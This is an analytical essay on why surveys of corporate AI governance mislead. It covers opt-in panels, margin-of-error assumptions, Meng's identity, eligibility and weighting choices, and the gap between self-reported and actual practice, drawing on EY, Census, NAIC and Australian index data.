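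AI can now complete questionnaires as well. Langer cites an estimate that 4.4% of answers on Prolific, a panel company, are AI-affected, and a study of several panels that found evidence of AI in 6% to 19.6% of cases, except on one panel, where the figure was 41%. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, dispute the case for alarm, arguing that such research fails to distinguish people who use a chatbot to help write their answers from programs that hold a panel account and complete surveys unaided. They also say the 4.4% study gives no sign that routine checks were applied first. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Because a survey of AI governance consists mostly of tick-box questions, people who polish their written answers with a chatbot would do it little harm, but programs posing as executives would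 do much more.

Fake answers distort figures for rare events the most in relative terms. Suppose that a tenth of a survey's sample is fake. If 40% of genuine respondents have a formal AI policy and 90% of the fake ones claim to have one, the survey would show a rate of 45%. If 3% of genuine respondents have experienced a serious AI incident and half of the fake ones claim to have, the survey would show about 8%, more than double the true rate.

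Langer recommends trap questions, such as asking skydivers to choose their favourite parachute from a list of brands that don't exist. A survey of AI governance could include an invented standard in its list of frameworks and remove anyone who claimed to follow it.

### What "plus or minus 4 points" assumes

In March 2026 EY published a poll of 500 US technology leaders that Atomik Research had conducted online. All were directors or above at organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt important projects that failed safety and ethical standards, while 42% said halting them required the board or the chief executive. EY gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level.

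The 4-point margin of error matches the formula for a random sample of 500 people when half of them give a particular answer, which is when the margin is widest: 1.96 × √(0.25/500) = 0.044, or 4.4 points. The formula is valid only if Atomik chose the 500 at random from all the leaders the survey was meant to represent and everyone it chose replied. EY doesn't say how Atomik found them. If they came from an opt-in panel, as is common for commissioned online surveys, the 4-point margin has no sound basis.

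Gallup, a polling company, explains that members of opt-in panels have no known chance of selection, so the standard formulas don't apply. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) agrees in its report on online panels, and calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample misleading. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", a range that depends on a statistical model linking the sample to the population. AAPOR's *Understanding a credibility interval* advises the public not to rely on it as they can on a margin of error. EY's methods note describes no such model.

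The margin is also calculated as if the 500 leaders gave independent evidence about companies. The US has only a few thousand companies with 5,000 or more staff across all industries, so a sample of 500 technology leaders could easily include people from the same company. If they worked at 250 companies, two at each, and colleagues always agreed, the poll would contain only 250 independent answers, and the margin for a random sample of that size is 6.2 points.

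### Meng's identity and a worked example

A margin of error covers only chance. Meng derived an exact expression for the whole error of a sample average, including the part that arises because some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others:

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × s

Here N is the number of companies in the population and n is the number that answered. The standard deviation, s, measures how much companies vary. For a yes-or-no practice it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share of companies that have the practice. The correlation, r, is between answering the survey and having the practice, across the whole population. It is positive if companies with the practice are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely, and close to zero in a random sample with full response. The identity follows from algebra, so it holds for any sample, provided the answers are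 true.

Nobody has measured r for AI governance. As an illustration, suppose that 40% of 100,000 companies test their AI systems before release, that 1,000 companies answer a survey about this testing, and that r is 0.02.

- s = √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49
- √((100,000 − 1,000)/1,000) = √99 = 9.95
- error = 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.49 = 0.097, or about 10 points

The survey would report that about 50% of companies test their systems, when the true figure is 40%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 3 points, so the published range would run from 47% to 53% and exclude the true figure.

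In this example, a correlation of only 0.02 means that about 12 in every 1,000 companies with the practice answer, compared with about 8 in every 1,000 without it. A difference of that size seems quite possible for a questionnaire on AI governance, which may appeal more to managers who are proud of their programme than to those with nothing to report. The correlation could also be negative, since companies with the practice may be more likely to have cautious legal departments that forbid staff to answer outside surveys.

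Meng also shows how many randomly chosen companies would give an estimate as accurate, on average, as the biased sample. The formula is n/(N − n) × 1/r², which here gives (1/99) × (1/0.0004), or about 25 companies, compared with the thousand in the biased sample.

Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't reduce the error. If the sponsor sent out four times as many invitations and companies responded at the same unequal rates, 4,000 would answer and about half would still report the practice. (The correlation would double, because it depends partly on the overall response rate.) The error would stay at 10 points while the published margin of error shrank from 3 points to 1.5, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

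### Vaccination and elections as tests

Measuring r requires a reliable count to compare with the survey. For COVID-19 vaccination, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled a count of people who had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this count with three online surveys.

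| Survey | Typical number of answers | Participation among those invited | Overstatement by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. The Facebook survey collected 250,000 responses a week, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

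Axios-Ipsos also used an online panel, but not an opt-in one. The research company Ipsos had recruited members by post from a random sample of addresses and given tablets to those without internet access. The 50% participation rate doesn't count people who declined to join the panel. Two of three other small or medium-sized online polls also missed the official figure, so small size did not guarantee accuracy.

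The Census Household Pulse overstated vaccination by more than 10 points even though it began with a random sample. The Census Bureau picked households at random from those for which it had an email address or a mobile number, about 81% of the total, but more than nine in ten of the people it contacted didn't answer. The Bureau weighted the answers by education and race, but weighting corrects only for measured characteristics, and vaccinated people were apparently more likely to answer for other reasons.

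Researchers who worked on the Facebook survey defended it in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They argued that r, the correlation between being vaccinated and answering, is a limited guide to a survey's quality because it doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues accept that their estimate of r also captures the effects of question wording. But both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, as well as its level. As vaccination came to depend more on personal choice, r could rise even if nobody's willingness to answer had changed.

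A biased survey may not reliably show change over the years. Once AI policies become a matter of choice for most companies, those that adopt them may increasingly be the well-run companies that also answer questionnaires. Repeating a survey with the same questions and the same kind of panel could then exaggerate the growth in policies.

Other countries had similar results. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German vaccination surveys with official figures for adults under 60 and finds a median error of 9.8 points. Of the 29 statistically significant errors, 24 were overstatements. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a survey with about 25,000 answers a week had an average error of 37 points, while a designed survey with about 2,700 had an average error of 14 points.

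Elections provide another test. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines 60,000 people from YouGov's panel, whom the organisers of a large academic survey had selected to resemble US adults in characteristics such as sex and race. This is more careful than the quotas in most business surveys. Before weighting, the sample still understated Donald Trump's 2024 vote share. The error was so large that the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people would, and the 88 in Wyoming about as accurate as a random sample of 17. The survey's final weights removed most of the error, but they used the election result, which pollsters don't have in advance.

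Chooi also reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5 by estimating r from the 2016 election and using it to correct the 2024 figures. This correction requires a past case in which the true figure is known. AI governance has no equivalent of an election result or a dose count, so neither a consultancy nor its clients can learn how biased its panel is. These tests involve individuals, and companies may behave differently, but the results suggest that an error of 10 points is ordinary for an opt-in sample.

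### How eligibility rules change the population

A survey's sponsor can change its results by deciding which companies qualify. The effect is large because a small number of companies employ most of the workforce. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, compares the distribution of American firms with the samples in two surveys of AI use: the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers senior business leaders.

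| Number of employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of Census sample | Share of Atlanta Fed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% |
| 50 to 249 | 4.1% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 34.4% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% |

About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so a survey that accepts only companies with 20 or more staff excludes most firms but still covers most jobs. EY's 98% comes from a survey with a billion-dollar threshold, and the US has only a few thousand public companies of that size among roughly six million employers.

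Surveying only AI users has a similar effect. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. If 40% of those firms had an AI policy and no other firm did, a survey of AI users would correctly report 40%, while the correct figure for all firms would be about 7%.

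The same paper reports that 32% of firms used AI when weighted by employment. To see how weighting changes the result, suppose 95 companies have 10 staff each and five have 1,000 each, and that ten of the small companies and four of the large ones have an AI policy. If each company counts once, 14% have a policy. Weighted by employment, the figure is 69%, because the companies with a policy employ 4,100 of the 5,950 staff.

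The firm-weighted figure suits a legislator who wants to know how many companies a new rule would affect. The employment-weighted figure is better for estimating how many workers are at companies with a policy. Neither measures how many customers are exposed to poorly controlled AI, because a lender with 40 staff might score a million applicants a year.

Weighting explains only part of the gap between surveys of AI adoption. The Atlanta Fed's survey found that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI, while the Census figure was 18%. Allen attributes a considerable share of this gap to differences in the samples and the weighting. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. The other 46 must have other causes, such as which companies take part, who replies for them and how the question defines AI use. Official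 estimates can therefore differ even on whether companies use AI, which is a simpler question than whether they control the risks.

### The Census Bureau's business survey

BTOS is the best available model for measuring how common a practice is among US companies. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), summarising the working paper, describe a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, drawn to represent all non-farm employers with receipts of at least $1,000. To publish results every fortnight, the Census Bureau divides the sample into six panels and contacts each one every 12 weeks for a year. Each round gets about 20,000 replies.

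About 117,000 businesses, around 10% of those asked, answered the Bureau's special set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026. Because the Bureau selected businesses at random, companies couldn't volunteer and panel firms couldn't substitute more enthusiastic ones. The results could still be biased if the 90% that didn't reply differ from those that did. If AI users were one and a half times as likely as other firms to reply, the true rate of AI use would be 13%, not the survey's 18%. If non-users were one and a half times as likely to reply, it would be 25%.

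The Household Pulse failed with a response rate only slightly lower, which shows that this risk is real. But the Bureau's staff know the size and industry of the companies that didn't reply and can adjust for both, which a consultancy using a panel usually can't. Even the range from 13% to 25% is much narrower than the range of published figures on AI policies.

The survey's main limitation is that it covers AI use rather than risk management. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) says the latest AI questions cover the use of AI in 15 business functions, changes such as staff training and new workflows, investment in technology, and firms' reasons for not using AI. It mentions no question about AI policies, responsible managers, testing or incidents. The two other surveys in Allen's comparison also cover AI adoption and use. The Bureau could fill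 much of this gap by adding one question. At an adoption rate of 18%, 117,000 replies would include roughly 20,000 AI users, far more than any consultancy has questioned about governance.

The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked about governance in their 2024 survey of AI in British financial services. US insurance regulators have gone further by using their legal powers to obtain answers.

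### Questionnaires under examination authority

US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Between November 2024 and January 2025, 16 states questioned health insurers about AI under their authority to examine companies' conduct (NAIC, 2025). Insurers qualified if they had more than $250 million in premiums nationwide and did business in one of the 16 states, or if they held a significant share of a relevant market there. The regulators received 93 completed questionnaires but didn't publish how many they had sent out, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate.

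The best-known result is that nearly 92% of the insurers had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's own. The memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives lower figures for more specific practices. Of the 84 companies that answered the question, 63 (75%) tested the outcomes of their algorithms for bias, 59 (70%) audited their models, and only 53 (63%) documented how their models performed on unfair discrimination, one of the main things insurance law is meant to prevent.

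The regulators also asked about governance practices separately for each part of the business, such as fraud detection or approving treatment in advance. The share of insurers that reported having a practice ranged from 57% to 80%, depending on the practice and the part of the business, and transparency towards consumers was the least common. An insurer can therefore have principles on paper that don't reach every department, and a survey with a single question on governance would miss this.

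When a regulator can legally require answers, it is harder for a company with poor controls to stay out of the sample, and a false answer carries more risk than it would in a poll. But insurers also have more reason to give the answer their regulator wants, particularly when asked whether they follow the regulator's own principles. The answers are still self-reported, although regulators have been working on a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems directly. Individual answers are confidential, so outside researchers can't check them against other records.

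The results don't extend to smaller insurers or to other industries. Comparing types of insurance is also difficult. Humphreys reports that 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring its use. However, the regulators counted generalised linear models, a long-established statistical method, as AI for health and life insurance but not for car or home insurance.

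### Academic and international surveys

University researchers can take more care over their questions, even where they can't compel answers. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a study by researchers from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 1,000 organisations around the world. The team reviewed existing models of how organisations mature in their use of AI, found none detailed enough, and built its own. It used that model to choose the survey's topics and the answer options for each question.

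The model scores organisations separately on organisational maturity, which covers company-wide measures, and operational maturity, which covers measures applied to particular AI systems. A single governance score would hide any gap between the two. Because the model is published, other researchers can also see what each level means and use the same definitions, which is rarely possible with a consultancy's maturity score.

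Nobody could have drawn the study's 1,000 organisations at random from all those in the world, because no complete list exists. Accenture sells advice on AI, so it has the same commercial interest as other consultancies, though its academic partners and the published method provide some protection against bias. The organisations also reported on themselves. The study can therefore show which measures tend to occur together and which are rarer, but it can't give a reliable percentage for companies in general or show that any of the measures reduce harm.

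The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has been unusually open about the same problem in its survey of AI use, which covered 840 companies, 120 in each G7 country. It warns that the results don't generalise to all firms in a country. The survey provider mainly contacted companies that were likely to use AI, and the OECD applied no weights, so the overall figures lean towards large companies.

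The OECD argues that comparisons between countries are safer because the provider used much the same procedure in each. This holds only if the procedure also produced the same bias in each country, which the OECD could not check. The samples are also small. Even if the 120 companies in one country were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The OECD chose not to publish results for groups of 30, and consultancies could easily be as candid about the limits of their own surveys.

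### A LinkedIn poll in a finance paper

A weak figure can seem more reliable when it appears in a research paper. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes a framework for controlling AI agents at financial firms. Its abstract opens by stating that "88% of surveyed finance professionals" report no operational governance framework for such agents. The survey was an informal LinkedIn poll in May 2026, according to the body of the paper.

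Aldridge and Krawciw don't state how many people voted, and they kept no individual responses. The 88% could represent seven votes out of eight or 880 out of 1,000. LinkedIn members mostly see polls from people they follow or through other members' activity, so the voters probably included many people already interested in the authors' subject. Several voters could have worked for the same firm, and some may have worked for firms that had no AI agents to govern.

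The paper acknowledges that the voters chose themselves, but argues that the true gap across the industry "is likely wider, not narrower, than 88%" because people who pay attention to AI were probably more likely to vote. This would follow if those people tend to work at firms with better governance. But they might instead be the people most frustrated by a lack of governance, and therefore the most eager to vote, in which case the poll would overstate the gap.

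In terms of Meng's identity, Aldridge and Krawciw assume the sign of r without evidence. The 88% is also close to the maximum, so the true figure could be at most 12 points higher but up to 88 points lower. The paper does have better evidence, a count based on public regulatory filings, but the abstract puts the poll first and doesn't mention LinkedIn. An author who relies on the abstract could easily cite the 88% as the result of an ordinary survey.

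## What respondents know and what they admit

A survey that reaches the right companies can still get wrong answers, because the respondent may not know what the company does or may not be willing to say so. Surveys of AI risk management almost never check for either problem. Self-report bias is the gap between what respondents say about their organisation and what is true.

### How an honest-looking answer can be wrong

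Suppose a survey asks the chief information officer of the bank in the earlier example whether the bank tests its AI systems for bias before release. The bank tests its loan model, but it doesn't test the customer chatbot that the marketing department bought.

The officer may not know about the chatbot, or may assume that marketing tested it. The officer may also wrongly answer "no" out of ignorance, for instance if the people who test the loan model work in a risk department the officer rarely deals with.

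The officer may also report a planned practice as a current one. If the board approved a testing rule in March that takes effect in September, an officer surveyed in June may well say the rule is in place, because the decision feels settled.

Third, the officer may know the true answer but misreport it to look good. Testing is part of the officer's job, so answering "no" means admitting failure, even in an anonymous survey.

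Some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A hurried respondent who reads "We have robust processes to prevent unfair treatment" will find it easier to agree than to search for exceptions.

Ignorance can push an adoption figure up or down. Reported plans, vanity and easy agreement nearly always push it up.

### One executive as a witness for a large company

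Most surveys in this field question one person per company and treat the answer as the company's. That works for a shop with ten staff, but at a company with 20,000, no single person sees how every department uses AI, and some executives admit it. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, the full account of its second 2025 survey, reports that only half of the organisations that let employees build their own AI agents had high visibility of what those employees were doing. Among companies that ban the practice, 12% admitted that they couldn't see whether staff obeyed. An executive who can't see this cannot know whether all the company's AI systems go through a risk assessment, even if they say so in a survey.

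Executives also disagree about who is responsible. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay, asked corporate leaders in February and March 2026 who was accountable for AI strategy. According to Fortune (2026), 32% named the C-suite as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the C-suite, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. Some of this spread reflects real differences in how companies are organised, so a survey that always questions the same job title will often reach somebody who isn't in charge.

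Senior people may have little first-hand experience of AI either. Fortune (2026) reports that in an international survey of executives by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 24% used AI for one to five hours a week and 7% used it for longer. The other 69% or so used it for less than an hour or not at all. Executives can oversee a technology without using it, but they are then relying on what other people report.

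### EY's test of what executives know

Unlike most sponsors, EY tested its respondents. It asked the 975 C-suite leaders in its second 2025 survey to match the appropriate controls to five AI-related risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*, the risks included non-compliance, poor-quality data and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Only 12% of respondents got all five right.

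| Role | Matched all five correctly |
|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | About 25% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% |
| All respondents | 12% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% each |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% |

The result is less dire than it sounds, because a respondent who made one mistake counted as a failure. If every executive had the same chance of success on each of the five risks, a 12% rate of perfect scores would mean that they got about 65% of the individual matches right (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12). For chief executives, the figure would be about 57%. EY doesn't publish the results for each risk or the number of options, so readers can't tell how many of the correct answers were guesses.

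If EY questioned equal numbers in each of ten roles, it had about 98 chief risk officers, so the difference between 11% and 12% is about one person. That is too small to show that chief risk officers did worse than their colleagues, but the data do show that the executives formally responsible for risk had no measurable advantage in choosing controls.

The same 975 people reported that their companies had adopted seven of ten responsible AI measures on average, and 85% said that their companies continuously monitored AI agents. The test doesn't prove these answers false. A chief executive who can't name the right control for poor-quality data may still know that the company has an AI committee. But respondents need the knowledge that EY found lacking to judge whether controls are appropriate, effective or complete. AuditBoard's question about a "fully implemented" programme requires such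 a judgement, although its respondents were specialists in risk, compliance and audit and might have scored better on EY's test.

EY's respondents were also very reluctant to say that their organisation had no plans to adopt a measure. Across all the measures, fewer than 2% said so. In a 2024 Australian survey, described below, nearly half the organisations on average had no plans to adopt a given practice. EY's companies are much larger, which must explain part of the difference. But an executive risks nothing by saying "we plan to", since nobody returns a year later to check.

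### The Australian Responsible AI Index

The most detailed evidence on self-report bias in this field comes from a survey that asked the same people to rate their performance and list their practices. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) reports answers from 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy at Australian organisations with at least 20 employees. Fifth Quadrant, a research company, recruited them through a specialist business panel for a 15-minute online questionnaire in April and May 2025. The Australian government sponsored the work through its National AI Centre. Every organisation already used AI or was introducing it, so the results don't describe Australian employers in general.

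The respondents were senior, but few were specialists. A fifth were chief information or technology officers and 18% were general managers or directors. Only 5%, about 21 people, headed AI governance, risk or ethics.

Respondents first said which of 45 responsible AI practices their organisation had carried out, such as setting up a risk committee or testing models regularly. They also rated its performance in 13 areas from 0 to 10. Fifth Quadrant called a rating of 8 or more "high confidence" and compared it with whether the organisation had reported carrying out a related practice.

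| Area rated | Rated 8 to 10 | Practice compared with it | Had implemented it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control or intervention | 58% | Specific oversight measures for autonomous or self-learning systems | 23% | 35 |
| Explaining decisions and letting people contest them | 57% | Recourse for members of the public whom AI harms | 30% | 27 |
| Clear leadership accountability | 51% | Clearly designated roles | 25% | 26 |
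| Ongoing monitoring and auditing | 56% | Mechanisms for ongoing auditing | 31% | 25 |
| Regular, rigorous testing | 54% | Regular, rigorous testing | 34% | 20 |
| Structured compliance records | 52% | Comprehensive documentation of AI development | 49% | 3 |

Fifth Quadrant's headline gaps include 35 points for human oversight, 33 for testing and monitoring, and 27 each for accountability and contestability. The 33 is hard to explain, since the published percentages for testing and monitoring give gaps of 20 and 25 points. The 35 is arithmetically correct but depends on an unfavourable comparison. It uses oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems, which a company with a simple forecasting tool doesn't need. The survey also asked about mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions, which matches the confidence question better. Using the 37% who had those mechanisms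 reduces the gap to 21 points.

Other comparisons make the respondents look better than they should. The gap for compliance records is 3 points because Fifth Quadrant compared them with documentation of AI development, the most common of the 45 practices. Comparing them instead with structured records of how respondents used their AI systems, which only 32% kept, gives a gap of 20 points.

The testing row is the best evidence because its two questions use nearly the same words. The same 418 people answered both, so at least 20% (about 84 people) rated their testing highly without reporting that they did it. Some may have innocently given the company credit for a vendor's testing, since more than two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems from outside vendors.

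Respondents were also inconsistent about standards. About a third said that their organisation had the ISO standard for AI management systems in place. That standard requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, yet only 25% of the sample had clearly designated roles, so at least 8% claimed the standard without meeting one of its basic requirements. They may have meant that the company had read it or was working towards it.

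Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) found a wider gap with a different method. It asked 413 decision-makers whether they agreed with eight favourable statements, such as that leaders could be held accountable for the impact of their AI. On average, 78% agreed, while 29% had carried out the practices that Fifth Quadrant chose as examples. Because all the statements were favourable, respondents inclined to agree with any statement would have raised the first average. Some of the practices were also poor matches for the statements. For privacy and security, Fifth Quadrant compared the 84% who said that their systems complied with the regulations with the 31% who had reported security vulnerabilities. A company that complies and has found no vulnerabilities would count towards the gap.

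### How plans raise the Australian score

The index turns the 45 practices into a single score out of 100. A practice in place earns two points, a planned practice earns one, and anything else earns none. Fifth Quadrant then groups the practices into five dimensions, such as fairness and transparency, and rescales each to 20 points. The mean score in 2025 was 43.

The 45 published implementation rates average 32%, or between 14 and 15 practices per organisation. Roughly 11 of the 43 points in the average score are therefore credit for plans.

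The scoring can rank a company that has only plans above one that has acted. An organisation with none of the 45 practices in place but plans for all of them would score 50, which puts it in the "Implementing" tier. Fifth Quadrant describes organisations in this tier as having "solid frameworks". An organisation with 22 practices in place, spread evenly across the dimensions, and no plans for more would score about 49 and fall into the tier below.

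Half credit for a planned practice would be reasonable if companies carried out about half of their plans. The 2024 index allows a rough check because it published the share of organisations that planned each practice within 12 months. In 2024, 27% had clearly designated roles and another 16% planned them. If all had followed through, the 2025 figure would have been 43%, but it was 25%. For oversight of autonomous systems, 23% had measures in 2024 and 20% planned them, but the share with measures was still 23% a year later. Fifth Quadrant drew a fresh sample each time, so companies new to AI may have replaced those that carried out their plans. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that a plan deserved half the credit of a working practice.

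### What the contradiction can prove

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) compares self-assessed performance with "actual implementation", but both are self-reported. Nobody inspected the testing of the 54% who rated it highly or the 34% who said they did it. The Australian gap therefore shows that many respondents were inconsistent, but it can't show how many companies test their AI.

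The true rate could be lower than 34% if some respondents counted plans or colleagues' intentions as practice. It could also be higher, because respondents who were unsure whether the engineers ran regular tests may have left the box blank. The questionnaire contained about 125 practices and ratings, besides questions about the respondent and the company. In 15 minutes, that leaves about seven seconds for each, too little time to ask a colleague.

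There is still reason to trust the practice figures more than the ratings, because a colleague could in principle contradict a false answer about whether a practice took place, whereas a rating of 8 out of 10 cannot be checked this way. The list of practices was also long and specific enough that respondents had to admit to omissions a general question would have let them overlook.

A second group of Australian organisations shows that a matching average proves little. Nearly 250 organisations have assessed themselves with an online version of the index, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that their mean score was 44, close to the panel's 43. It treats this closeness as a sign that the score is a fair reading of the country. But the two groups' scores were distributed quite differently. The lowest tier held 31% of the self-assessors and 17% of the panel, and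 the highest tier held 21% and 12%. The most common practice among the self-assessors was engaging business leaders on responsible AI, at 53%, compared with 28% of the panel.

The self-assessors rated their ability to use AI responsibly 5.9 out of 10, while the panel rated its capability to build a responsible AI system 7.4. The questions differ a little, and companies that seek out a self-assessment tool may already be worried. But they wanted a report for their own use, and inflated answers would have made it less accurate.

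### When staff answer the same questions

Another way to test executives' answers is to ask the people who work for them. Section, a company that sells AI training and coaching, surveyed 5,000 office workers at organisations with more than 1,000 staff in the US, UK and Canada. In *Are your staff any good 'at' AI?*, Sellers reports that 81% of C-suite respondents said their company had a clear, actionable policy that effectively guided AI use, compared with 28% of employees who managed nobody. Executives were also more likely to report a formal AI strategy (71% to 32%).

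A smaller survey from December 2024 had a similar result. HRStacks' *AI Adoption is Dividing Workplaces, Survey Finds* reports that 89% of 800 executives and 57% of 800 employees said their company had an AI strategy.

These surveys compare executives at some companies with staff at others, so part of the gap may come from the mix of companies. Section also sells AI training, so it benefits from the message that workers need more help. But research on business ethics, where that incentive is absent, found the same pattern years earlier. In a survey of randomly chosen senior managers and junior employees at three firms, the managers had a significantly more positive view of their firm's ethics. In another survey, of more than 40,000 people in six countries, executives gave the most favourable assessments, followed by middle managers and then ordinary employees. The differences were significant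 in every country except India.

Executives and staff can disagree without either being wrong. A chief executive who approved a policy knows that it exists, and a claims handler who has never seen it knows that it doesn't guide how claims are handled. Executives can report more reliably than staff on written policy and assigned responsibility, but staff know more about whether controls work. A survey that asks executives about all three will therefore be least reliable on the controls.

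Secondhand accounts can blur the stages further. Sellers writes that 63% of respondents said their company had an AI policy, but the original source, Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), reports that 63% said their company "has or is developing" one.

### A closer look inside organisations

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a study that one software company commissioned of its own staff. An employee interviewed colleagues from 11 teams by video call between July and September 2026. Sixty-five people answered a question about the company's policy on AI tools and data, 64 from ten of the teams and one whom the study assigns to no team. Of these, 41 knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. Heavy users were little better informed. Of the 36 who used AI on most working days or nearly as often, 31 knew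 of no policy or were unclear on the details.

Verì doesn't establish whether a policy existed. If one did, 41 of the 65 didn't know about it, and an executive who reported it in a survey would have been telling the truth about a document with little influence. If there was no policy, six people claimed to follow one that didn't exist, unless they meant a rule set by their own team or a client.

The study's interviewer was a colleague, and the answer options didn't include knowing the policy and ignoring it, so nobody could admit to that. The eleventh team, where 31 of 33 people were heavy users, answered a different questionnaire that omitted the policy question. The 65 respondents were those willing and available at one company, so they can't represent software firms in general.

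Staff can also be unreliable sources. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people in product management, who decide what a product should do and when it is ready, and interviewed 25 others. They asked the survey respondents what they personally did to use generative AI responsibly.

- 46.9% considered data privacy and acted to protect it
- 42.6% had taken training in ethical or responsible AI
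- 30.0% tested for fairness or bias
- 25.4% audited their generative AI tools
- 14.2% carried out adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses
- 19.8% did none of the things on the list

These percentages are of individual respondents, so they can't be read as shares of companies. A product manager who never audits a tool may work at a company where another team does. The opposite mistake also appeared in the interviews, where several managers assumed that other teams had dealt with the problem. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." If those colleagues assume the same, they could all sincerely report in a survey that the company reviews its AI when no one does.

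Smith and colleagues also found that respondents whose organisation had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. They overstate this by describing the practice as 14 times more likely. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 14.4 times the odds would correspond to 43% of people with one, a little under nine times as many. As in EY's and PwC's comparisons, the same person reported both the policy and the testing, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observed the respondents at work.

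Direct observation is rare but informative. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation where a capable governance team supplied templates, training and coaching, but ordinary practitioners still largely failed to engage with them. After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, and the data scientist immediately denied that the project had any. The organisation could truthfully have reported nearly every practice listed in a governance survey, and the data scientist's answer would have been just as sincere but of very little use as evidence.

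### Questions that somebody could check

Better questionnaires would remove some of these errors. The simplest improvement is to ask about particular events. Instead of "Do you test your AI systems?", a survey could ask when the company last tested the AI system it uses most, who saw the result, and what changed. A respondent who doesn't know will find this hard to answer, and one who is reporting a plan will have no date to give. A survey should also let people say they don't know, and publish how many did. The questionnaire in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) asks for a specific example of a governance requirement that influenced the respondent's work, and offers "I don't know" beside its statements about governance and product quality.

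The difference between what companies say about AI and the specific measures they report can be large. AAP's *AI Irony* cites a survey by the research group Economist Impact in which 99% of companies said they were building AI skills, but 16% had structured internal programmes. Only 8% had enforceable frameworks for responsible AI, which are harder to claim on the basis of good intentions.

Management researchers have used scored interviews for two decades. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone plant managers at 732 manufacturing firms. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the plant tracked its performance, and kept asking for examples until they could score the answer against a fixed scale. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't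 know how well the firms performed. In later rounds, managers also rated their own firm from 1 to 10, and these ratings had almost no relation to the scores. A consultancy could assess AI controls the same way, although an interview costs far more than an online form.

Bloom and Van Reenen also had a different interviewer question a second manager at 64 of the firms. The two scores had a correlation of 0.73, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the variation in a single score was noise from who asked and who answered. That is a good result for careful interviews, and hurried tick-box answers are probably noisier. A survey of AI risk management could question three people at each company, such as the chief risk officer, the owner of one AI system and somebody who uses it daily. A control that all three describe probably exists, but if only the chief risk officer describes it, the company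 probably has a policy that hasn't reached its staff.

Anonymity helps when people are ashamed of the true answer, but not when an executive doesn't know it. In a 2000 experiment by the psychologists Anthony Ong and David Weiss, 74% of students who had cheated admitted it when they answered anonymously, against 25% when the researchers only promised to keep their answers confidential. EY's 2025 survey was already anonymous, and its respondents still reported having most of the measures it asked about.

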